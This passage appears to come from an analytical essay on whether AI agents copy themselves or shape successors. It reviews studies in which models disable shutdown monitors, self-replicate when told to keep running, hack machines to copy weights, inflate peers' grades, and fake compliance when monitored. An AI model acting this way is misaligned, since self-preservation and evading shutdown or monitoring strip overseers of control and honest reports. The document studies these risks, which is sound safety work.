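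The obstacle prevents a maker only from vouching in advance for everything that an equally strong successor might prove. The maker could still prove particular facts about its successor, such as that it will never open a certain valve, as engineers regularly do for programs. People also train apprentices without proof that the apprentices reason soundly, accepting good odds instead.

Some later work does the same. One participant in the discussion of *Seeking Collaborators*, a 2024 post by the researcher Abram Demski, reports having lost interest in the Löbian approach because results based on probability seem strong enough. Demski's *Understanding Trust* sketches such results for agents that maximize expected utility and use versions of updateless decision theory, under which an agent follows the policy it would have chosen before it made its observations. The aim is to learn which properties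 an agent would keep, since a safeguard is of little use if the AI has a motive to remove it.

These results can require a lot of foresight. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* relaxes the assumption that an agent knows exactly which action it will later find best. Errors in the agent's forecast carry over to the result without growing, so if the forecast is off by at most 2 units of utility, self-modification can look at most 2 units better to the agent than staying the same. For that apparent advantage to disappear in the long run, the agent's error has to shrink toward zero as it learns.

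### Does rationality require keeping a goal?

Salib holds that an AI should neither create nor become an AI with different goals. Southan, Ward and Semler deny that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals, and they give a reason to treat creating such an AI differently from becoming one. Their case rests on a distinction between ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for good reasons, and means-rationality, which is taking suitable means to the ends one has and is what the convergence hypothesis is about.

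In a simplified version of one of their examples, Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She knows she will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day, but she doesn't press it. She paints on the first day and stops on the second, when she no longer has the goal. She never fails to pursue a goal while she has it, so by their account she is never irrational. They call this the timing problem.

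A critic answered that Marian is irrational on the first day, when she decides not to press the button. She still wants the wall to be blue, and she knows it won't be unless she presses the button. Southan and colleagues had anticipated this objection. They accept that it is normally irrational to deprive yourself now of the means you will need later, but they make an exception when the means is the goal itself, because once the goal is gone there is nothing left to fail at. The critic replied that what makes you irrational is not taking the necessary means to a goal you have, rather than failing to achieve it.

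Other readers saw a disagreement about how agents score the future. Suppose the paperclip agent will make 10 paperclips today. Tomorrow it can make 10 more or, if it changes its goal tonight, 20 cakes. If it scores both days by its present goal, keeping that goal is worth 20 and changing it is worth 10. If it scores each day by the goal it has that day, changing is worth 30. The first method gives the agent reason to protect its goal, while the second, as one reader noted, would lead it to switch at once to a goal that is very easy to achieve.

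Southan replied that the argument depends on neither method and doesn't predict that agents will abandon their goals. Preserving a goal is usually useful and rationally permitted, but not rationally required. He also found it plausible that people will build AIs with self-protecting preferences, but said this would be a fact about those AIs, not about every rational agent.

The critic has the better case on Marian, because someone who wants a blue wall cares about the wall, not about a perfect record of pursuing current goals. But if Southan, Ward and Semler are right, it matters whether the maker still exists afterward with its old goal. If AI1 builds a separate AI2 that takes all the steel, AI1 still wants paperclips and now has fewer, so the timing problem doesn't justify its choice. If AI1 turns itself into AI2, no agent with the old goal remains. On their argument, then, AI1 still has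 good reason not to build a rival, but less reason not to rewrite itself.

Similar reasoning seems to apply to an agent that is about to wear out. Once the forest agent is gone, it no longer has a goal to fail at, so it would not be irrational for it to leave a carelessly made successor or none. Most people who have written a will would find this odd, because they care about what happens after they die.

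### Successors that accept correction

An agent that can correct a bad successor has less to lose by making one, so it is more willing to do so. People want the same protection against the AIs they build. An agent is corrigible if its goals give it no reason to resist changes, including shutdown, that come through agreed channels. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026) describes a way to turn nearly any goal into a corrigible one.

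In the paper's example, a robot crosses a grid to reach a target. On the way, it may receive a request to shut down, unless it first detours to a button that blocks such requests. To add some numbers, suppose the expected value for the robot is 10 if it goes straight there and ignores requests, 9 if it takes the detour, and 5 if it goes straight there and obeys. With its original goal, it will ignore the request, or use the button if it cannot refuse.

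Hudson's method lets the robot refuse requests without penalty, which makes the button pointless. The method scores each route by what the robot could expect if it refused, even when it accepts, and adds a small bonus for accepting. With a bonus of 0.1, going straight there and accepting scores 10.1, going straight there and refusing scores 10, and taking the detour and accepting scores 9.1. The robot receives this score when it chooses, before it moves, so it gains nothing by dodging a later request.

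A corrigible agent would be of little use if it built a successor that resists correction. An ordinary goal can give it reason to do so, because a helper that nobody can redirect is more likely to finish the job. Hudson therefore lets the agent refuse updates on behalf of itself and all its descendants, so such helpers lose their advantage. The method also subtracts a penalty for creating any agent that is not corrigible in the same way, and this penalty exceeds the largest difference the agent's choice could make to its original score. The resulting goal is provably "recursively corrigible", meaning that it is corrigible and gives the agent an incentive to create only agents whose goals are also recursively corrigible.

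Such an agent would decline to make some successors even if it was certain that they would serve its original goal well. Under the theorem, the agent loses no performance as long as nobody requests an update, but performance here is measured by the goal with the penalty included. The theorem therefore doesn't count any loss to the original goal from not making successors that would resist an update.

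Hudson's experiments tested whether agents would accept shutdown or a change to their own goals, not which other agents they would make. In one, three language models had coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating, and a monitor would shut them down if it caught them planning to cheat. When the models had the ordinary goal of passing and knew they could disable the monitor, they disabled it 73% of the time. With the transformed goal in their instructions, they disabled it 1% of the time, though they still tried to cheat 92% of the time.

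The proof for successors also assumes a known list of the actions that create incorrigible agents. Hudson does not try to define these actions fully and suggests that, for now, the list could consist of training a neural network on an incorrigible goal. That list would not include giving new instructions to an existing model, which is how the chief executives in the Avalon-M1 experiments got their specialists.

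## Do today's AI systems copy themselves or shape their successors?

Whether an AI system can copy itself and whether it would do so without being told to are separate questions that need separate evidence, because a model may have the ability without the inclination, or the reverse. Even if a model does copy itself without being told to, this supports the convergence hypothesis only if it did so as a means to some other goal.

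### Can they do it?

A language model that works as an agent has two main parts. Its weights are the billions of numbers that training adjusted, and its scaffold is the program that lets it run commands and use tools. A full copy needs both parts running on another computer.

*RepliBench*, a set of tests from the UK AI Security Institute, divides self-replication into four parts. The model has to get its weights out of a controlled environment, obtain money or computing power, start the copy on a new machine, and keep it running there without humans regaining control. The institute tested seven leading models on 20 families of simulated tasks. The best model scored above 50% on 15 of the families, but on only nine in their hardest versions.

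The score is the chance of at least one success in ten attempts, which is lenient. If the attempts are independent, a model that succeeds 7% of the time has a 52% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.93^10). That may be the right measure for a model that can keep trying unnoticed, but one that sets off an alarm on its first attempt may not get another.

All seven models failed a simulated version of banks' identity checks. They also struggled to get past realistic security around the weights and to set up copies that would last. Some reported finishing tasks they had not begun, and others identified the environment as simulated and refused to continue, so the scores may understate the models' abilities.

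On 11 of the 20 families, AISI found that the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. But a real attempt would have to get through every stage without detection. If each of four stages had an independent 60% chance of success, the whole attempt would succeed about 13% of the time (0.6^4). The tasks are also simpler than their real counterparts. AISI cautions in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that even a perfect score would not show that a model could replicate itself in the real world, or that it would try to.

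Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai have tested whether AI systems can copy themselves from start to finish. *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2024) reported that two systems built on freely available models from Meta and Alibaba could do so. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to 32 systems. A system succeeded if it started a separate copy with the same weights and scaffold, and the copy responded to a greeting. Eleven systems succeeded at least once in ten attempts. The best succeeded seven times, and one with about 14 billion parameters, small enough for a mid-range personal computer, succeeded three times.

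The researchers gave each system a login for a second computer and left its weights and code unguarded and within reach, though they withheld step-by-step instructions and left out some of the software it needed. A proprietary model would first have to get its weights off its developer's servers, which RepliBench suggests is one of the harder steps. Pan and colleagues suggest that earlier tests by OpenAI and Google DeepMind had not brought out everything the models could do, but they could not investigate further because the companies had published too little about their scaffolds and tasks. The Fudan results show that much weaker models could do the copying itself, but not that OpenAI's or Google's models could have escaped.

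In 2026, Palisade Research tested models that had to break into another computer before copying themselves onto it. Euronews' *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* (2026) called this the first known demonstration of autonomous self-replication, which is true only if we don't count copying onto a machine provided for the model. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of attempts and GPT-5.4 in 33%. A successful copy could then attack another machine and copy itself again.

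Opus and GPT-5.4 installed the weights of Qwen, a freely available model, rather than their own, so what they made was closer to a delegate than a copy. Qwen models that tried to copy their own weights succeeded less often, in 6% to 33% of attempts. The target computers also had weaknesses for the models to find. Experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* were more worried about criminals using AI agents to automate known hacking techniques than about AI getting out of control on its own.

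### Copying under instruction

In Pan and colleagues' main experiment, the systems copied themselves because the researchers told them to. Some of the models AISI tested avoided parts of a task that seemed ethically dubious, so we can't assume that every model will follow such an instruction. When a model does, we learn that it follows such instructions, but not that copying itself is one of its goals.

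Pan and colleagues also describe a case with no explicit order to replicate. They told a system, in an update file, that the old version would be shut down permanently because it might replicate itself. They asked the system to keep itself running and preserve its ongoing processes during the upgrade. It reasoned that the shutdown would interrupt those processes, and set up a running copy of the old version on a new server.

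The copying looks like the reasoning Omohundro predicted, since it was a means to an assigned goal. But it happened in a single trial, and the goal was already close to survival. Someone told to keep an old system running could reasonably think the instruction meant moving it to another server. A system that copied itself in order to finish translating a book would be stronger evidence. In another test, the researchers told the system to prevent its own process from being killed, and it arranged for an automatic restart, which again shows ability and obedience.

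### Offspring in a simulated world

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) let models reproduce but did not ask them to. They adapted Sugarscape, a classic simulation in which simple creatures compete for food on a grid, and used a grid of 30 by 30 squares. An agent used two units of energy to move and one to stay still, gained 50 by reaching a square with food, and died when its energy ran out. Reproducing took 150 units. The instructions explained these rules but gave the agents no goal.

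The main experiment on reproduction used only GPT-4o-mini, because unlimited population growth would have been too expensive to run with the other models. Food was plentiful, and the agents could not attack one another or share. Over 200 steps the population grew exponentially, with few deaths. Most agents reproduced soon after they had enough energy to do so, while a substantial minority stored more first. Masumori and Ikegami think this suggests "intrinsic reproductive drives".

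The agents might have reproduced simply by chance. At each step, an agent had to choose from a short list of actions, which in the published example were moving in one of four directions, staying put and reproducing. An agent choosing at random would try to reproduce one time in six, which could keep a population growing if there was enough food. The researchers compared the agents' movements with a random walk, but they report no such comparison for reproduction. The example prompt also lists the agent's parent and descendants, which strongly hints at what kind of simulation it is in. Even so, the agent in that example stayed put, although it had 343 units of energy and food all around it.

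Other experiments in the study covered eight models and tested survival more directly. When two agents started with 20 units each and no food, GPT-4o attacked the other agent in 83.3% of trials. The rate fell to 16.7% when GPT-4o was told, in one extra sentence, that it was a player in a simulation game. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked in half the trials with or without the sentence, and Claude 3.5 Haiku never attacked and usually shared. Every rate is a multiple of one sixth, so each condition probably had only about six trials.

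In another test, the researchers told an agent to fetch treasure from beyond a lethal poison zone. GPT-4o always obeyed when the path was safe, but it and three other models obeyed in only a third of trials when the path crossed the poison. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro always obeyed, but they got only about half as far as they did on the safe path, presumably because the poison killed them.

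Masumori and Ikegami suggest that models learn survival habits from human writing, which would make these results an example of imitation. The agents in the reproduction experiment had no assigned goal, so they are very unlikely to have reproduced as a means to one.

### What a model thinks it is

Whether a model wants a copy might depend on whether it thinks of the copy as itself. *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models* (Hao and Ho, 2026) gave models different ideas of what "I" refers to, then asked them about being changed, replaced and copied.

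One study trained five versions of each of five open-weight models (gpt-oss, Muse, Qwen, DeepSeek and Gemma). One version was taught that it was its weights and would end only when no exact copy of them existed. The other four were taught that they were, respectively, their model family, their goal, their stable preferences, and a single running process. The running-process version served as a control because a single running process is the only one of these that can't exist in two places.

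Each version learned from 1,200 short questions and answers about what it was and what would end it. Hao and Ho had another model check that none of this text expressed or implied a preference, intention or value judgment, or claimed consciousness. The text also didn't include the choices the models would later face, so if the trained models chose differently, they must have generalized from a description of themselves.

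In the first scenarios, a maintainer proposed to end only one feature of the model's deployment, which would not affect how well the system did its work. Versions trained to identify with their weights rejected the deletion of those weights 45 percentage points more often than the untrained models did. Versions trained to identify with other features also rejected the loss of their own feature more often, by 52 points for the running process, 27 for the family, 24 for preferences and 8 for the goal. But in 14 of the 20 comparisons involving features a version did not identify with, the trained versions were more willing to accept the change. Training had mostly redirected their resistance toward one feature rather than increasing it overall.

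In a related test, the model named the three features it would carry over to a second deployment. Every version became more likely to rank its own feature first, with increases ranging from 4 points for preferences to 74 points for weights.

Hao and Ho then asked each model whether an identical deployment elsewhere was itself, and whether it would let another deployment take over its work while its own was shut down and its weights deleted. They also proposed running a full copy somewhere that already had a system able to do the work. The original would carry on unchanged, so the copy would not help with the task. The table gives average rates over the five models.

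| What the model learned it was | Called an identical deployment itself | Accepted replacement by an identical deployment | Accepted replacement by an unrelated one | Approved a copy of itself | Approved a copy of an unrelated deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (untrained) | under 1% | 47% | 58% | 15% | 0% |
| Its weights | 70% | 74% | 18% | 53% | 29% |
| Its model family | 39% | 74% | 28% | 42% | 19% |
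| Its goal | 80% | 95% | 52% | 43% | 16% |
| Its preferences | 83% | 84% | 13% | 45% | 25% |
| A running process | 0% | 11% | 5% | 24% | 13% |

The replacement results fit Bostrom's point that the survival of a particular body may hardly matter to a software agent. Models that identified with their goal nearly always let an identical deployment take over, while those that identified with a running process usually refused, because that process would end no matter what replaced it. So a model can resist replacement without doubting that the replacement will do the job.

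Gemma's copying results differed from those of the other four models. Before training, Gemma approved a copy of itself 69% of the time, which accounts for nearly all of the 15% average for untrained models. The other four approved one 3% of the time or less, though gpt-oss usually refused to answer, which Hao and Ho counted as not approving. Training lowered Gemma's approval rate to between 3% and 12%. Without Gemma, approval rises from under 2% in the untrained models to 64% in those that identified with their weights, a larger increase than the averages for all five models show.

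Some of the increase was also unrelated to identifying with something that can be copied. Models that identified with their weights approved a needless copy of an unrelated system 29% of the time, while untrained models never did. Hao and Ho write that the running-process version never showed self-replicating behavior, but it approved a copy of itself 24% of the time, or 29% without Gemma. Perhaps training made the models more willing to approve such proposals, or to answer them at all.

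We can isolate the preference for copying oneself by subtracting approval for copying the unrelated system. Excluding Gemma, the difference is about 33 percentage points for the weights version and 13 for the running-process version. Identifying with something copyable seems to matter, but it accounts for only part of the rise from 2% to 64%.

### Control over a successor

Hao and Ho next told each model that it had built a more capable successor at its operator's request, and that the operator would then retire the model and keep a backup of it. The model could train the successor to see itself as the model's continuation, to be a separate individual that put instructions from the model and its backup ahead of the operator's, or to be a separate individual that took its instructions from the operator.

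| What the model learned it was | Continuation | Puts the model first | Follows the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (untrained) | 4% | 0% | 96% |
| Its weights | 11% | 4% | 85% |
| Its model family | 48% | 8% | 43% |
| Its goal | 44% | 10% | 46% |
| Its preferences | 43% | 17% | 41% |
| A running process | 10% | 4% | 86% |

The successor would have new weights and run as a new process, so it could not be the same self for models that identified with their weights or their process. Those models mostly chose a successor that followed the operator. The other three versions chose a continuation nearly half the time.

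Hao and Ho describe this as reproduction against the operator's instruction, but the scenario gives no instruction about which kind of successor to choose and leaves the decision to the model. The description of the continuation also doesn't mention whose orders it would follow, so choosing it didn't mean rejecting the operator's authority. The clearest sign of a bid for control is choosing a successor that puts the model first. This was less common, but rose from 0% to 17% in the models that identified with their preferences.

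In another scenario, the models could adjust the successor's training data, which contained equal amounts of text from six groups of assistants with different ideas of what they were. Raising one group's share to half would make the successor more likely to adopt that group's idea. The models favored the group that matched their own training between 67% and 88% of the time. Even those that identified with a running process did so 69% of the time, although no successor could be the same process. The models may have favored their own group because they thought its description was correct, rather than because they wanted to preserve themselves.

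A final scenario let the model pass on a feature of itself, such as its goal, separately from its belief about what a self is. No backup of the model would remain. It could give the successor its own goal or a different one, and could choose whether to train the successor to identify with whichever goal it received. The family, goal and preference versions passed on their own feature in 94% to 98% of responses, and usually trained the successor to identify with it. They almost never gave the successor a different feature while training it to share their belief about what a self is. Hao and Ho conclude that these models promoted the belief only as a means of continuing themselves.

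But the untrained models also kept their own preferences 98% of the time. When Hao and Ho asked some of the models to configure a successor for an unrelated system, they mostly preserved that system's features too. The gpt-oss version that identified with its goal kept its own goal 94% of the time and the other system's goal 96% of the time, which looks like a habit of leaving settings as they are. Muse showed more favoritism. Its preference version kept its own preferences 95% of the time and the other system's 72% of the time.

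In all these results, the models chose among written options in a single reply. They had no tools and no access to their own weights, and each version was trained only once. Hao and Ho present the copying result as approval of a proposal, not an attempt to carry one out. The result also isn't evidence for the convergence hypothesis, because the copy would not have helped with any task. It suggests instead that a model can favor having more copies of itself because of what it has been told about its identity.

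### Protecting other models

An AI might also act to keep another model in existence. Potter and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, gave eight leading models routine jobs that threatened another AI agent. In some, the model had to grade the agent's poor work, and an honest grade would lead to the agent's shutdown. In others, the model had to clear or move files on a server that held the agent's weights. Nobody asked the model to protect the agent, and the model learned only how well the two had worked together before.

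All eight models sometimes protected the other agent. They inflated its grades, disabled the shutdown setting, pretended to comply when they expected monitoring, or copied its weights to another server. They did this more often for agents that had been cooperative, at rates of up to 99%, but also for some agents they recognized as uncooperative. The models also protected themselves more when another agent was present.

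According to Fortune (2026), the researchers suggested that the models might protect other AIs because they learned from human writing to protect others, have a general aversion to harming other agents, or feel something like "AI solidarity". A later replication, *Peer-Preservation in LLMs*, helps to choose between these explanations. It tested five of the models and confirmed the direction of the effect in most scenarios, although the rates for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the original by more than 20 percentage points. New experiments replaced the AI agent with a human employee who would be fired for a low score. Across four models, protection for the human and for the AI did not differ significantly.

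This is strong evidence against a special loyalty to AIs. A model that inflates a colleague's grade to save the colleague's job is behaving like a soft-hearted manager, which is still a problem for anyone relying on the grade. Claude models sometimes refused the task because they considered the shutdown unethical. The behavior also does not seem to increase steadily with ability. In the Qwen3.5 family, from 2 billion to 397 billion parameters, smaller models generally protected their peers more.

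Further training may change how a model protects other agents without making it do so less often. In a small model called OLMo, the combined rate of the four kinds of misconduct stayed at around 16% through three stages of training. A developer who tested only for copying the other agent's weights would have thought the problem was nearly solved, because that rate fell from 9.1% to 2.8%, but the rate of behaving differently under monitoring rose from 0.7% to 5.0%.

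*Peer-Preservation in LLMs* also mentions that the OpenAI agents in the Hugging Face incident built a message board and took unauthorized actions to help one another. Allies are clearly useful to an agent with a hard task, so this fits the convergence hypothesis better than the grading experiments do. But the agents were helping others that already existed. Similarly, a model that moves another model's weights to a safe server preserves that model rather than creating a new agent to carry on its own work.

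### Building newer models

AI systems already do much of the work of making newer ones. Hao and Ho note that models generate training data, evaluate partly trained versions and steer training runs. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Opus 4.8. The systems do this work because people direct them to, so it is not evidence that they want successors.

Hao and Ho cite a 2026 experiment by Raymond Douglas and colleagues in which a model that had learned a persona, or character, through fine-tuning directed the replication of that persona into fresh weights. So a model can help reproduce its own character in another model, at least in an experiment set up for the purpose.

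Researchers could test whether models would do this unprompted by asking one to prepare training data for its successor with a fixed mixture of viewpoints, then checking whether it secretly favored its own views. They could also vary whether a like-minded successor would help with the model's task. If the model altered the data only when such a successor would help, it would be shaping its successor for an instrumental reason. If it altered the data in both cases, a better explanation would be a preference for models like itself, or a habit of repeating what it had learned about itself.

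## Would agents that reproduce come to dominate even if few choose to?

Suppose a world contains 1,000 agents, and 990 of them each make only one replacement when they wear out. The other ten each leave two agents like themselves. After ten generations there are still 990 agents of the first kind, but the reproducers have doubled ten times, from 10 to 10,240. Their share of the population has grown from 1% to about 91%.

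No agent had to change its goals for this to happen. The ten may have valued offspring for their own sake, or a software fault may have made them copy themselves. Reproduction has become common, but it may still serve only a few of the goals an agent could have, so it has not become a convergent instrumental goal. Someone who saw only the later population therefore could not infer that most goals favor reproducing.

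If p is the reproducers' share of the population, and each leaves r times as many descendants as any other agent does, their share in the next generation is

p′ = rp / (rp + 1 − p)

In the example r is 2, and the reproducers outnumber the rest after seven generations. If r were 1.1 they would need 49 generations, and if it were 1.01 they would need 462. Even 462 generations would take only about 15 months if the agents copied themselves every day.

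### What selection needs and what stops it

According to the biologist Richard Lewontin, natural selection requires that individuals vary, that their descendants tend to resemble them, and that the variation aff
ect how many descendants they leave. If only half of the reproducers' offspring took after them, the number of reproducers would stay at ten, while the number of other agents would slowly increase.

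Selection can continue even when the total population is limited. If there is room for only 1,000 agents, and both kinds fill vacancies in proportion to their offspring, the formula still holds and the reproducers still reach 91%. A limit does keep the reproducers from dominating if the other agents can hold their places and pass them on to their replacements. If there is energy for 1,500 agents and no agent can evict another, the reproducers stop growing at 510, or 34%.

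The other agents could also enforce a rule against reproducing. They would have to destroy at least half of the offspring in every generation to stop the reproducers from increasing. If they destroyed 40%, each reproducer would still leave 1.2 descendants on average, and the reproducers would outnumber the rest after 26 generations instead of seven.

Faithful copying helps limit reproduction if the original agent had a rule against uncontrolled growth. Suppose it makes a million copies and forbids them to make more. If each copy has a one in a million chance of losing the rule, the chance that at least one copy loses it is 63%. If the chance per copy is one in a trillion, the overall chance is only one in a million. Software can copy files at least this accurately, but accurate copying won't protect the rule if somebody changes it deliberately, or if the agents redesign their successors and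 the successors' goals drift.

A singleton could stop selection by deciding which agents reproduce, as long as it kept control and its own parts did not start competing.

### Does selection favor AIs over humans?

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety argues that selection is already shaping AI. His two main claims in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) are that competition between companies and between countries may make natural selection a dominant force in AI development, and that natural selection tends to produce selfish behavior.

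Suppose one company tells its AI never to break the law and a rival tells its AI not to get caught. The second AI can do everything the first can and a few profitable things besides, so the rival might do better and others might copy its design. Or suppose one AI is easy to switch off and another is built into all of a company's daily operations. The second is more likely to be around in five years, whether or not it cares about surviving. Traits can also spread without literal copying, because developers reuse designs and training data, and competitors imitate whatever sells.

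Hendrycks contrasts this "fitness convergence" with instrumental convergence, and the two can predict different behavior. He thinks an AI obsessed with paperclips would do badly among rivals without that obsession. Hoarding power can also reduce an agent's fitness, meaning its success at spreading. An agent might spread further if it gave up some power in order to create others and made them slightly different, since exact copies share weaknesses. Selection could therefore favor making new agents even where an agent that only wanted power would not make them.

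He also argues that the forces that produced cooperation among animals may not protect us. Animals often help those who can return the favor, but humans may eventually have little to offer. Animals also help relatives, but AIs will have far more in common with one another than with us. And although cooperative groups can defeat selfish ones, a group of only AIs might defeat a group of humans and AIs.

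However, his definition of selfishness covers any behavior that spreads an agent's own information, often at others' expense, whether or not the agent intends it. An AI that automates a task and leaves people jobless often counts as selfish, and by the same standard spreadsheet software was selfish too. Such a broad definition makes it easier to show that selection will favor selfish AIs, but it also means that an AI's being selfish is weaker evidence that it will be dangerous.

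The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, object that what selection produces depends on who controls reproduction. People bred many kinds of dog to be meek and obedient, and often killed the ones that bit. This breeding met all of Lewontin's conditions, yet it produced something close to the opposite of selfishness. AIs are domesticated in the same sense, because humans decide which systems to develop, release and retire. Boudry and Friederich add that domesticated AIs could still be dangerous, since an army could breed them to be lethal, just as some people breed dogs to fight.

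Hendrycks anticipated this objection. He says that breeders compete too, so a developer selects whatever keeps it in business, and it matters little whether we call this natural or artificial selection. But the distinction helps predict what the AIs will be like, because most customers want software that does what they ask, and a company can lose business if its product deceives them. Competition would favor deceptive AIs mainly where customers could not tell they were being deceived, or did not mind because the harm fell on someone else.

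Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, who research biology and AI, are more worried than Boudry and Friederich. Their paper *Evolvable AI* (2026) distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. Boudry reports in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that they find the comparison with farm animals falsely reassuring, because breeders chose cows for their milk, which did not make cows harder to control, whereas developers select AIs for intelligence. Boudry replies that chess programs have far surpassed grandmasters without becoming harder to control. But a chess program can only choose chess moves, so it is weak evidence about an agent that can send emails and run code.

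*Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) makes the stronger point that a breeder of complex AIs can judge them only by how they behave, and that tests may miss rare but catastrophic failures. Selecting the systems that do best in tests also favors any that behave better in tests than elsewhere. Hendrycks gives the example of Volkswagen cars whose software reduced emissions only during official tests. Boudry and Friederich answer that an AI would hide its selfishness only if it was already selfish, so deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. That is a good reply to anyone who thinks that selection must produce scheming AIs, but a system can pass tests by behaving differently in them without any wish to survive, as the Volkswagen cars did.

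All of these writers agree that AIs that "went feral" and reproduced without human control would be dangerous. In Tierra, a simulated world in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time, parasites evolved though nobody had set out to breed them. The writers disagree about how close real systems are to this. Müller and colleagues cite the system that copied itself after Pan and colleagues told it to keep itself running. But for AIs to evolve, their copies would also need to differ in ways they could pass on. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, want regulators to have a measurable test of when a system has reached that point.

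Feral AIs might be very hard to eliminate because clean-ups would select for resistant copies, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Suppose there are a million copies, of which 100 are resistant, and each clean-up destroys 99.9% of the ordinary copies but only half of the resistant ones. The first clean-up leaves about 1,000 ordinary copies and 50 resistant ones. If no copies reproduce in the meantime, the second leaves about one ordinary copy and 25 resistant ones. The few remaining copies can start the population growing again, and nearly all of them are resistant.

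Boudry expects an arms race rather than a catastrophe, because computer viruses and security software have competed for decades without either side winning permanently. This record is less reassuring than it seems because, as he and Friederich note, most computer viruses have no source of variation, so defenders have mainly fought programs that changed only when a human rewrote them.

### Farms that share their beer

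In Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023), a critic asked why Hendrycks had drawn such extreme conclusions without a formal model, when evolutionary biology and economics have many such models. The economist Sylvain Chassang has since built one in *Interactive Alignment* (2026). Chassang assumes that humans have already lost control of which agents reproduce, and asks whether a population of agents could still look after humans.

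The agents are farmers. Half grow barley and half grow hops, and each needs a partner from the other half to make beer. A farmer can send some of its beer to humans, who give nothing in return, and invests the rest in expansion. In each round some farmers die, and the survivors win the vacant places in proportion to what they invested.

Suppose that most farmers send half their beer to humans, but 1% keep it all. If everybody trades with everybody, the selfish farmers invest twice as much as the others. If every farm is also replaced in each round, the ratio of selfish farmers to others would double each round (r = 2), and the selfish farmers would make up 91% of the population after ten rounds. Agents could therefore come to dominate without especially wanting to reproduce, if they spend less than others on anything other than growth.

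The generous farmers could refuse to trade with selfish ones. This works at first, but a farmer who shares its beer and trades with anyone does at least as well as a choosy one. Choosiness can therefore disappear, and then nothing keeps selfish farmers out. To prevent this, the farmers could also refuse to trade with anyone who doesn't follow the same trading rules, including this one. Chassang calls these farmers norm enforcers and proves that they can drive out any rare newcomer with weaker rules.

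But they can do so only while the newcomers are rare. Let u be the share of selfish farmers. A selfish farmer finds a willing partner with probability u and invests all its beer. An enforcer finds one with probability 1 − u and invests half. The enforcers grow faster only if

(1 − u)/2 > u

which means that u must be below 1/3. A run of bad luck that takes the selfish farmers above a third of the population will tend to end with a wholly selfish one. To reverse this, the enforcers would have to grow from nothing to two thirds. Chassang proves that if changes of type are rare and equally likely in both directions, the population will spend almost all its time selfish. Even with only ten farms, it would consist of enforcers about 0.2% of the time.

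Chassang's remedy is a "pragmatic" enforcer, which shares its beer and shuns outsiders only when its own kind form a large majority. Otherwise it behaves like a selfish farmer. If it shares only when its kind make up more than two thirds of the population, its kind never grows more slowly than its selfish rivals. When there are just these two types and changes of type are very rare, the population is entirely pragmatic at least half the time. The humans get no beer whenever the pragmatists are in a minority, but they lose less in the long run.

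Chassang also ran simulations in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna made the decisions for 100 farms over 100 rounds. Each farm had a written constitution, which its trading partners could read and which the model revised after every round. The table gives averages over ten runs for each starting constitution.

| Starting constitution | Share of beer sent to humans | Total beer sent to humans | Matches that led to a trade |
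|---|---|---|---|
| Share half | 14% | 2,371 | 99% |
| Also shun partners who don't share | 22% | 3,412 | 92% |
| Also shun partners who aren't choosy | 27% | 3,472 | 76% |
| Same, but relax the rules when others share little | 33% | 4,334 | 77% |

The third group sent humans a larger share of its beer than the second, but hardly any more beer in total, because the farmers rejected so many trades. The pragmatic farmers did best, but sharing declined over time in every group, and in the first three it averaged only about 6% by the last 20 rounds.

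Selection may not be the main cause of that decline. In each round, the model had a one in four chance of overwriting one of a farm's ten possible principles, chosen at random, so the rule about sharing had a 2.5% chance of being lost. Even if farms had expanded at random, only about 8% of family lines would still have the rule after 100 rounds (0.975^100), unless a later revision restored it. The differences between the groups are better evidence of selection, because all four faced the same rate of overwriting. A further experiment could give the vacant farms to farmers at random and measure how much of the decline remained.

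The remedy also requires agents to see one another's real rules and to need one another's help. Chassang accepts that it would fail if a few producers could do everything themselves. Cannon's case for decentralization depends on the same condition.

Agents may already be reproducing ideas rather than whole copies of themselves. Chassang notes that no report of the Hugging Face incident suggests that the agents made full copies of themselves. But they shared methods on their message board, and one agent adopted a predecessor's mistaken belief about how its task was scored. Another recognized that an attack was out of scope but continued, partly because its peers were doing it. A third read the same board, judged the attack unethical and refused. Ideas can therefore spread among agents with no common ancestor, but an agent can also reject them.

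### What machines need

According to another argument, known as substrate-needs convergence, self-sufficient machines would inevitably make the Earth uninhabitable for humans, whatever goals the machines had. Machines wear out, so they would have to produce their own spare parts. Any component that happened to change its surroundings in ways that led to more components like it would become more common. Because machines need different conditions from humans, these changes would gradually make the planet suit machines and kill people, and no system of correction could detect them all.

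The first steps are plausible if the components vary and pass their differences on, although standardized parts and accurate copying would leave less variation for selection to act on. But the conclusion doesn't follow. Imperfect correction can keep harmful changes in check if it removes them at least as fast as they build up. Machines could also have different needs from ours that are still compatible with them. By the argument's own account, hardware can tolerate a wider range of temperatures and pressures than we can, so machines could work in conditions that suit us. They might still do better in a colder or drier world, and change the planet for that reason. But to show that they would, we would need to know how much they would gain and what they would have to give up, and we can't infer either from selection alone.

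### The missing probes

The debate about extraterrestrial life offers one way to test these ideas against observation. In 1980, the physicist Frank Tipler argued that any civilization able to communicate between the stars would also build self-copying probes. It would have to build only the first one or two, and their descendants could explore the whole Galaxy within about 300 million years, a small fraction of its age. We have found no probes in the solar system, so Tipler concluded that no such civilization exists in the Galaxy.

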